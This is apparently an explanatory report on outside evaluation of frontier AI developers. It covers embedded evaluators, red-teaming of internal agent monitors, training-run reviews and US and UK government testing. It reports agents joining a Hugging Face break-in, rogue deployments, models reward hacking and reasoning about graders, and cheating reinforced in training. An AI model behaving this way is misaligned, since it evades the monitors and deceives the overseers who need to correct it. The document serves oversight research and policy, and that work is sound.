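AI developers often use their newest models internally long before releasing them to the public. The models write code, run experiments and help to train and monitor other models, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two examples of what could go wrong: a misaligned model might run unauthorized copies of itself inside the company, or sabotage its successor. A test just before release comes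 too late to prevent either. Outsiders may never test a model that the developer doesn't plan to release.

The danger also depends on the model's surroundings, such as which systems it can reach and how quickly someone reviews an alert about its behaviour. An evaluator cannot see these through an API, and the developer's figures may be falsely reassuring. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its internal traffic went unmonitored, but the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring.

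Other faults begin in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. If the grader has a flaw, the model may learn to exploit it. The model may also start to reason about the grader. During one phase of reinforcement learning for OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which the model mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. Later training can remove the visible signs of a bad tendency but leave the tendency itself, in which case testing the finished model won't reveal it.

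Anthropic has disclosed one such fault, a technical error that made the rewards in 8% of training episodes depend partly on the model's private reasoning. This could teach a model to write reasoning that scores well, which would make the reasoning less useful for detecting deception. An outsider with only the released model could not have discovered the error.

### Seven choices in designing an embedded assessment

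In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get access to the developer's internal systems, staff and documents. Charnock and colleagues say this access should be comparable to that of an employee who does similar risk assessments, or of a senior researcher on model alignment. Evaluators could work remotely, but deep access may be safer on site, where it does not depend on the evaluator's own security.

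Their September 2026 paper sets out seven choices that the two sides have to make, with a recommendation for each.

| Choice | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Monitoring of internal AI agents; limits on what agents can reach; model alignment; other areas, such as protection of the weights | At least the first three |
| Information | Systems, staff, documents | All three; the developer must give a specific reason for refusing a request |
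| Duration | Fixed, flexible, continuous | Continuous |
| Timing | When the developer chooses, periodic, after certain events, unannounced | Continuous presence, plus targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| Terms | Access rights, security, independence, legal protection | Agree all four in advance |
| Disclosure | Nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
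| Escalation | No procedure, a senior safety employee, the board, a government body | The senior employee, then the board for serious or unresolved concerns |

The monitors are programs, often AI models themselves, that search the records of agents' work for harmful actions. Evaluators would check how much activity the monitors cover, how accurate they are and whether a person sees each alert in time to act. METR found that monitors caught 80% of bad behaviour on average when they could read an agent's reasoning, and 52% when they could not. Evaluators would therefore also check whether the reasoning still reliably shows what the agent is doing.

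Evaluators working on alignment would examine whether training rewards bad behaviour and whether current methods will still work on stronger models. The developer's own tests may not answer these questions. Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in a reward-seeking model called Hacker-Opus, although the model was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Charnock and colleagues suggest asking the developer's researchers whether they expect their methods to hold up for three, six and twelve months and, if not, whether replacements will be ready.

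Evaluators need all three sources of information because each can expose gaps in the others. An internal study might report a high detection rate because it tested only weak attacks, and a live test would reveal this. Staff can explain how they apply a written procedure in practice, but they may hold back in front of outsiders. Korbak, Wang and Balesni worried in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the way OpenAI handled their dismissal in October had made colleagues afraid to speak.

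A fixed evaluation period makes costs predictable, but a deadline may discourage evaluators from following up something unexpected, and the results soon go out of date. A developer that chooses when to hold a review may pick a time when it expects a good result. A regular schedule avoids that but gives the developer time to prepare. Unannounced visits prevent such preparation, but the developer may have to find staff at short notice or even pause a large training run. A continuous presence avoids most of these problems but requires more staff on both sides.

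Developers and evaluators are likely to disagree most about publication. An "exit clause" that lets a developer block the report after seeing the findings might persuade more companies to take part, but it would also suppress the reports that the public most needs to see. Charnock and colleagues instead recommend a narrow right to redact, with the evaluator saying whether the redactions matter to its conclusions. They also recommend that the developer then publish which recommendations it accepts and why it rejects others. Eventually, they would like evaluators to be able to take the most serious unresolved concerns to a government, but they expect this to be hard to arrange while assessments are voluntary.

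### Three engagements at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR (2026) carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems in March 2026. One of its employees, David Rein, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security for its internal agents. Anthropic gave him substantial access to the relevant systems and had staff available to answer his questions. He found several previously unknown weaknesses, none of which severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6.

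METR described one weakness as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a remote tester would probably have missed it. Anthropic fixed another within 24 hours. But the exercise was a one-off. In its account, METR mentions no test of what happens after a monitor raises an alert, and no formal procedure it could have used if Anthropic had declined to fix a problem.

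OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation after the Hugging Face incident. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be misaligned, went to its offices to examine how the agents had behaved. They planned to spend two days there but spent six, because the first data had limitations and OpenAI invited them back twice. They worked through about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, and had to leave much of the analysis to other AI agents, which were often unreliable and used about $400,000 in API credits. The investigators concluded that one of the main motives of the agents under investigation was to understand how the scoring worked.

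The investigators could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. They estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that the scope agreed with OpenAI on 29 July also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. The omission was serious because OpenAI's own analysis found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training had reinforced it. Nobody outside the company could check that analysis. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the report, except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms.

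In a separate engagement at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, Rein and Kaufman, one from METR and the other from Redwood, tested the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents for misbehaviour (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026). They had access to the company's codebase, the monitor's instructions and settings, and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They found new weaknesses, which they described in a 61-page report for OpenAI's research and security staff.

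OpenAI was already changing the system when the evaluators arrived. They examined the version in place on or before 21 July, so their findings do not show how well the newer version works. OpenAI told METR that it had since repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards. METR had not checked the repairs when it published its account in October, as Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) noted. Evaluators working inside OpenAI continuously could have tested the repairs.

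### The Frontier Risk Report

Evaluators can learn a good deal about a company's internal use of AI without working inside it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. The companies also answered a detailed questionnaire about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was progressing.

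METR investigated whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It divided the question into means, motive and opportunity: what harm the agents could do, whether they might attempt it, and whether they could succeed despite the safeguards. It concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against security measures and monitoring. METR expected the robustness agents could achieve to increase substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

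The report covers companies rather than single models, and METR did not time it to a product launch, so METR could examine models that the public might never see. METR combined what the companies told it with its own tests and Rein's findings at Anthropic, but it had to rely on the other three companies' answers for most of what happened inside them.

METR had more editorial freedom than in earlier work, when some companies could review and approve its reports. This time the companies approved only the release of their own non-public information, and METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy. But any company could have withdrawn silently before giving that approval, so readers cannot tell whether another one did.

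METR also disclosed that it drew attention to redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It said it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had influenced such decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, but the report is of little use for judging which company manages the risk best.

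### Apollo's proposal for training runs

In July 2026 Apollo Research proposed that outsiders assess the training of a model as well as the result. It was mainly concerned with scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Apollo expects signs of scheming to appear partway through training and then disappear, because the model stops writing them down or the developer trains them away. MINT Research describes three tiers of access in the proposal:

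- Checkpoint evaluations give assessors versions of the model from different points in training, along with large amounts of raw reasoning. Assessors test these versions through an API or supply tests for the developer to run.
- Data evaluations add the material that shaped the model, including example answers, practice tasks, the systems that graded them and records of the model's attempts.
- Process reviews examine the developer's decisions during training, such as adding data or replacing a faulty task, and what it had seen that led to each decision.

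Apollo has already done work of the first kind on o3. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late checkpoint sided with the grader against the developer's preferences 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier checkpoint. The training run included no safety training, so these figures do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released, but they show how much a tendency can change between checkpoints of the same model.

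Testing a checkpoint shows only how the model behaves on the assessor's tasks. Training records could show whether it also deceived its trainers on its training tasks. If it did, and the grader scored those attempts well, training would have repeatedly reinforced the deception.

The argument for process reviews is that small decisions can together cause a problem. Suppose a developer notices a model reasoning about how to deceive its trainers and adds training examples with more honest reasoning. That correction may be sensible, but if the developer repeats it often enough, the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while its behaviour stays the same. An assessor would have to see the whole sequence of corrections to recognise this.

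Apollo hopes to do these assessments itself, so it has an interest in persuading developers to accept them. It does not claim they would help much with ordinary debugging, since a developer's engineers are better placed to find the faults they already care about. Some developers also examine their own training. Anthropic screens its training tasks in advance but says that some problematic ones got through. It has not measured how well the screening works, which outsiders could do.

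These assessments can run alongside training without delaying a release, unlike tests of a finished model. Apollo suggests starting with an old training run, or with the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave differently. Charnock and colleagues think small samples of training data would reveal few trade secrets, because the data is mainly sensitive in bulk.

### What the companies promised and what they have done

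In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to host embedded evaluators. He promised the team ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic could redact legally privileged, commercially sensitive or security-sensitive information and other parties' secrets, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. On 12 September Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged employee-level access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

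The AI Evaluator Forum, which wrote the AEF-1 standard, endorsed embedded assessments and set minimum conditions for them. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators must have control over the text, receive no payment tied to the result, declare any conflicts of interest and have no major business dealings with the developer. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the assessments "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

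OpenAI published principles for outside assessors on 22 September. They include giving the company time to fix problems before the assessor publishes them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). On 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Published terms |
|---|---|---|
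| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert safeguards, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire, which studies models' internals | Training runs, using its own tools | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets priorities within the agreed access; a further test of monitoring is planned |
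| Transluce, a non-profit research lab | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; one public report |

These terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

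OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant their requests for more access. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which outsiders have the fewest other ways to examine. However, Transluce takes no payment and can disclose every request that OpenAI refuses. It can also bring disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive Transluce's unredacted findings.

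Apollo may publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI's employees only if the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not simply because it dislikes a finding.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. He thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work for OpenAI. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public will probably learn less from it than from the other three assessments.

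Within three weeks, Apollo Research and OpenAI were disputing the scope. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had announced work on training, testing and internal use. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as writing in early December that OpenAI was treating "one part of one model's training" as the whole assessment. OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a conclusion. Apollo could at least make the disagreement public, because it had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work.

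All three completed engagements, at Anthropic and OpenAI, began before the September promises. METR's publication list, *Updates*, shows two outside reviews of Anthropic's August risk report by 5 November but no second stay at the company. The list would not show other evaluators' work there.

### Objections from the host's side

Evaluators in the building may learn trade secrets by overhearing conversations or seeing systems unrelated to their task, and they could later join a competitor. Practices in other industries show how a host can limit this exposure. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank on site, its team works in a lockable room and has read-only access to the relevant systems. In the United States, nuclear plants must escort visitors in protected areas.

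International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors, who check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, may visit only agreed points within a facility, and the country must consent to each inspector, partly to protect industrial secrets. OpenAI's approval of Transluce's staff is similar, though a developer could misuse such a veto to keep out critics. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who must wait before joining a competitor might pose less risk than the developer's own employees, who may be free to join one at once.

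An evaluator's notes could become evidence in court. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, a US federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report on the breach. The contract can require evaluators to warn the developer of any such demand and to seek confidential treatment, but it cannot override a court. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will have to bear much of this risk, since the purpose of an assessment is to find problems. They also point out that this is unfair to companies that volunteer, which may be sued over what evaluators find, while companies that refuse are protected by their own secrecy. Requiring every developer to be assessed would remove that advantage.

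Working with inside evaluators takes staff time, because engineers have to explain their systems and lawyers have to review documents. Standard contracts and a designated contact would reduce this work, and much of the setup resembles what a company already does for a new employee. An incident can cause larger losses. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face break-in had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", though nobody can show that an earlier assessment would have prevented it. The shortage of evaluators may be harder to overcome. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but few organisations have suitable staff, and those working inside one developer are not available to test another's models.

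Evaluators who spend months with a company's staff may come to share its assumptions or hope for a job there. Regulators accept this risk in exchange for constant scrutiny. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps examiners on site at banks with assets above $500 billion. To limit the risk, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. AI evaluators could adopt the same rule and rotate staff, but because there are so few specialists, it may be more practical to have colleagues outside the company review the findings.

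These measures deal with individuals who become too friendly, but an evaluation organisation also has a reason to stay on good terms with its host. METR, Apollo and Transluce need an invitation, whereas bank examiners and nuclear inspectors work for regulators with a legal right to enter. METR's account of its Frontier Risk Report shows that this dependence can affect what an evaluator publishes even when the host has no right to approve the text.

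## Government testing in the United Kingdom and the United States

Like METR and Apollo Research, government testers in Britain and the United States, despite state backing, have mostly depended on developers' consent.

### What a state brings to a test

To judge whether a model would help someone sabotage a power grid, a tester needs to know how such attacks work and who might attempt them. Much of that knowledge is classified, so only staff with security clearance can turn it into test questions. UK AISI lists access to such knowledge as the extra benefit of independent testing by a state body. It says that working out how a model could lead to harm often requires "highly sensitive information about specific paths to harm" and about the people who might follow them.

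Government testers have no product to sell, but their governments may want to use the developer's models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 that directs US national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff. One of those agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), also decides under Executive Order 14409 which models have dangerous hacking capabilities. An agency that hopes to use a model may find it harder to judge that model impartially.

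These advantages give a tester no legal power over a developer. UK AISI had no right to more than its three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, and it could not have ordered a delay if it had found something serious.

### How UK AISI chooses and designs its tests

In its first year, UK AISI concentrated on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones. It could estimate a model's capability in advance from the computing power used to train it, because the two tend to rise together. UK AISI acknowledged that this method could miss other risky systems. It thought a better programme would test at several points in a model's life: when the model overtook the previous best during training, when the developer added a major feature such as web search, and when outsiders found a new way to make an existing model more capable.

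The institute's early tests covered four areas: misuse, mainly for chemical, biological and cyber attacks; effects on society, such as manipulation of people's beliefs; the ability of AI systems to act on their own; and the strength of safeguards.

Ideally, the institute designs a test by starting from a possible harm. It maps the steps that lead to that harm, such as those a criminal with little training might take to attack critical infrastructure, and identifies which model abilities would remove obstacles along the way. It then writes tests for those abilities. If the concern is a beginner, the prompts should read as if a beginner wrote them, and the institute may take them from recorded conversations with real users. The tests also have to cover every kind of help the attacker might need, because a model can be good at one branch of hacking and poor at another. Where a realistic test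 would be dangerous, the institute uses a harmless substitute and asks experts whether it measures the same skill.

The institute's long-term aim is to decide in advance which scores would show that a model had crossed a threshold of severe risk. This would make it harder to explain away an awkward result afterwards. The institute was still working towards such thresholds when it described the plan.

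Experts also attack models by hand. They may follow a script of well-defined steps, such as the stages of a particular crime, or start from a broad goal such as "make a lot of money" and see how far the model gets. This shows in detail what a model can do, but the experts usually try each scenario only once, so it gives little indication of how often the model would succeed. The institute runs its tests with Inspect AI, software that it wrote and released for free, so other evaluators can build tests in the same format.

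In its first year or so, UK AISI reported results for four language models. By the end of 2025 it had assessed 30. Some of its findings have changed products. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports on weaknesses in the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from assisting biological misuse. The company responded with engineering fixes and further training for its filters. Developers have their own reasons to accept such help, since a faulty filter embarrasses them and fixing it takes little work. A finding that required months of delay would be much harder for them to accept.

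### CAISI's agreements and its loss of influence

CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. In August 2024 it announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer.

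CAISI extended its coverage on 5 May 2026 by signing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Under these agreements, developers may supply versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had renegotiated its two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the announcement a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

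CAISI had by then completed more than 40 assessments (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). That number is not directly comparable with UK AISI's 30 models, because CAISI may have assessed the same model more than once. A task force from several agencies, supervised by CAISI, tests models for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons.

By 2024, the British and American institutes had also signed a memorandum of understanding and begun testing models jointly. Joint testing lets each institute check the other's methods and may save the developer from answering the same questions twice, but it doesn't give either institute a right to access the model.

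On 9 June, a month after the May agreements, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put Executive Order 14409 into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much of that work should be public. On 30 June Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter asking the White House to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible. The work cited in the *CAISI Letter* (2026) includes an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, published two months earlier.

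The reported limit applied to publication, so CAISI could go on testing. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says CAISI was only peripherally involved in the main decisions of that summer, when the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The Commerce Department, to which CAISI belongs, formally made the decision on Mythos and Fable, but Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among people close to the president. It concludes that CAISI has the right expertise but lacks money, authority and influence.

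Chris Fall, who had recently become CAISI's director when it signed the May agreements, resigned after three months in the post. He was the third head of the government's AI testing to leave in about a year, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The order that moved the centre of US testing away from CAISI was stricter in draft. A May 2026 version would have required a 90-day review before release and given the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models, according to The Next Web. President Trump called off the signing ceremony on 21 May because he thought the policy could weaken America's technological lead. He signed a narrower order on 2 June.

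Section 3 of the order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three departments 60 days to set up a five-part testing process. They were the Treasury, the Department of War acting through the NSA, and Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. They had to consult NIST, but it did not share the lead.

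1. The departments build a classified benchmarking process that measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The threshold above which a model becomes a covered frontier model comes out of this process. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
2. The director of the NSA makes the determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others.
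3. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and disclosure apply to that access.
4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. These partners receive the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.
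5. Nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model.

The third part of the order sets a review period of up to 30 days, counted back from the date trusted partners get the model. Press reports usually describe the period as coming before public release, which is later. If partners received a model on 1 October and the public on 15 October, the government could have had it since 1 September, about six weeks before the public. Thirty days contain about 21 working days, slightly more than the 20 that AEF-1 recommends, but 30 days is a maximum and a developer could offer only three days.

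The threshold covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at cyberattacks would not be a covered frontier model, though CAISI could still test it under its own agreements. The Congressional Research Service sees further gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also warns that federal computer systems become a new target for thieves when they hold sensitive details about models.

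The bar on licensing limits only what section 3 authorises, and the order elsewhere leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. The suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 later in June was based on export controls. The government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they returned, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Developers invited to submit their next model voluntarily had therefore just seen that the government could use existing powers to restrict access to models.

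### The unpublished framework

The White House completed the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August 2026 but did not publish it. On 4 August, officials met companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to go through it. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended or heard about those meetings and spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (2026).

| Matter | Executive Order 14409 | The framework, as Axios' sources described it |
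|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold of cyber capability | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks; open models excluded |
| Security during review | "Appropriate" requirements | High-security storage, limits on employees' access, detailed logs of who uses the model |
| Reviewers | NSA director, after consultation | Officials from several parts of the administration |
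| Stage of the model | Under development | As close to public release as possible |
| Trusted partners | Chosen jointly | Identity unclear |

Testing a nearly finished model gives results that apply more closely to the product but leaves the developer less time to act on them. The exclusion of open models is harder to defend on security grounds, since nobody can recall their weights after release. The framework reportedly states that nothing in it limits open models after release, so the government may have feared that reviewing them would look like a first step towards restricting them.

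The vagueness caused practical problems for companies. In another Axios *Scoop* (2026), from 9 September, sources said that companies still did not know how to approach the government, who would review the models or how to tell whether a model was covered. One source summed up the official definition as "you know what I mean".

That month more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy favoured the largest developers because officials had left most smaller and open-source companies out of the briefings (reported in Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*).

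Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, had already sued for the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's view that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products, and which customers could have them, without any legislation authorising it to do so. The first batch of records was 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces some of them.

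On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found in response to a narrower request. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index that came with the refusal. One record is the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. In another 28, mostly emails, the government told AI developers which trusted partners it had cleared to receive a covered model before release. The earliest dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework was ready. The government says the partners' names come from confidential customer lists it had received. This suggests that developers propose their own customers and officials approve them. If so, a company with no existing contract would have little chance of becoming a trusted partner.

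### The case for secrecy and for asking nicely

The government has a good argument for keeping the benchmark secret. A developer that knew the tasks could train a model to fall just short of the threshold, and a hostile state could learn which attacks American agencies consider hardest to stop. The names of trusted partners are sensitive too, because they would show an attacker which companies hold an unreleased hacking model. In its October letter, the government said that disclosing the records it had classed as national security secrets could cause "grave damage to national security". It also cited commercial confidentiality, legal advice and the privacy of presidential discussions.

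These reasons apply less well to the framework, which is seven pages of procedure. The order requires a classified benchmark but not a secret framework, and in August an official implied that the framework was unclassified. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them," the official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The government could publish the steps, the security rules and the qualifications for partners while withholding the threshold, the tasks and the names. Forlini quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, calling the secrecy "baffling".

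The argument for voluntary testing rests mainly on speed and competition. The order's opening section rejects "overly burdensome regulation" and credits light rules with the country's lead in AI. O'Brien, reporting for the Associated Press, linked the delay in signing the order to the same concern. A voluntary scheme can also start quickly, without waiting for Congress, and change as models do. In return, developers that take part may work more closely with the defence and civilian agencies that know most about cyberattacks.

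A purely voluntary scheme would work best with companies that already wanted scrutiny. The American scheme also reaches other companies, but only because refusing may be unwise. The government worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 launched on 9 July, less than a month after it restricted Anthropic. A company in OpenAI's position had strong reasons to cooperate, but it had no published standard to meet and no public procedure for challenging a decision. In October the administration's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents, so the administration's preference for voluntary rules may be weakening.

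### Who checks the NSA's judgement

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, objects to how much authority section 3 gives one official. In its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark contained a faulty task, or the threshold were set at the wrong level, no outside expert would be able to notice.

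The order gives the director the final decision in the sentence directly after the one about the threshold, and no other official can designate a model. The wording leaves some room for a different reading, because three departments share responsibility for developing the benchmark and the director must consult several colleagues. That consultation, however, takes place within the government.

Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These laboratories, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and those run by MITRE, work for the government under long-term contracts. They already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. The centres would assess the evidence, but agencies would still make the decisions, much as outside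 assessors examine cloud services before US agencies authorise them. An extra assessor would add time and cost, but Liu considers this manageable because the centres already hold contracts with the department.

This would make the assessor more independent of the developer than of the government. The centres rely on the Defense Department for contracts, and the NSA is part of that department. They would probably catch technical mistakes, but they might hesitate to contradict a director who had already made up his mind about a model.

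Liu's second proposal is that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does, in consultation with the NSA and CISA. A hospital or small utility could then see whether it qualified. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that should get better security tools, but a frontier developer is unlikely to count such organisations among its important customers.

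### The dispute over British access

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that in August it was still unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. In September, the British government learned that it might not be able to continue the testing it was already doing.

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior official explained that "they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. According to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to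 the institute.

The companies did not object, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, which cites Politico (*США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки*, 2026). Anthropic also limited the institute's access to another new model, Claude Mythos 5.1. President Trump had said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models.

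A request to wait can have the same effect as a ban. If the US review takes the full 30 days and the developer releases the model as soon as it ends, the British testers get no time with the model before launch. They can still examine the public version, but their findings cannot influence the decision to release it. By contrast, both countries' institutes tested Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February.

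The American government had some reason to want to see models first. If a model could break into government systems, officials would want to repair them before anyone abroad learned how. But that argument applies mainly to the models most capable of hacking, and the official who explained the policy mentioned only the companies' nationality. Britain also had something to offer in return, since a second team with different tests might find dangers the first had missed.

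The administration had reversed its position by 11 October, when the Telegraph reported that American developers could again share models with UK AISI before release. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters account carried by the Straits Times, described a softer stance on international safety work.

UK AISI lost its access because its arrangements were with companies that had more to fear from the US government than from the British government. The institute had done nothing to lose the access, and neither company had publicly complained about its testing. The US government had only made a request, but three months earlier it had shown that it could take a company's newest models off the market. The British government had no comparable power over either developer. A British law requiring tests before a model went on sale there would have given the companies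 a reason to refuse the request, though they might have delayed their British launch instead.

The reversal restored access on the old terms, so another request could interrupt it. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported the same day that the British government was preparing to push for tougher security measures and international regulation of AI.

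## Laws that require outside testing or audits

By December 2026 the European Union and three US states had passed laws on how developers of frontier models must manage severe risks. Only the EU's law lets a public authority demand access to a model and test it. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, and California and New York require developers to publish their safety procedures. The United States has no equivalent federal law, and testing under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary.

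### Auditing a company and testing a model

A compliance audit checks whether a company has done what the law or its own policy requires, while a model test measures what the model can do or how it tends to behave.

Suppose a developer commits in its safety framework to have staff ask every new model 500 questions about pathogens and to hold back any model that answers more than 60% correctly. An auditor checks that the test records exist, that the score was below 60% and that the right executive approved the release. If the model refused a third of the questions, the score is poor evidence of its capabilities, but the developer still passes the audit because it kept its commitment. A developer that forgot to run the test would fail, even if its model were harmless.

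The gap can be large, because attacks on a model's internals can recover knowledge that prompts do not, as Che and colleagues found. If a developer promised only prompt tests in its framework, an auditor could not fault it for stopping there.

An audit can also find problems that no test of the model would reveal, such as unanswered alerts or careless storage of the weights. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work as intended. Such audits improve on self-reporting, but they are easy to mistake for tests of the models themselves. The Washington Examiner's headline, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, suggests that auditors will examine the models, which the law does not clearly require.

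### The European Union's AI Act

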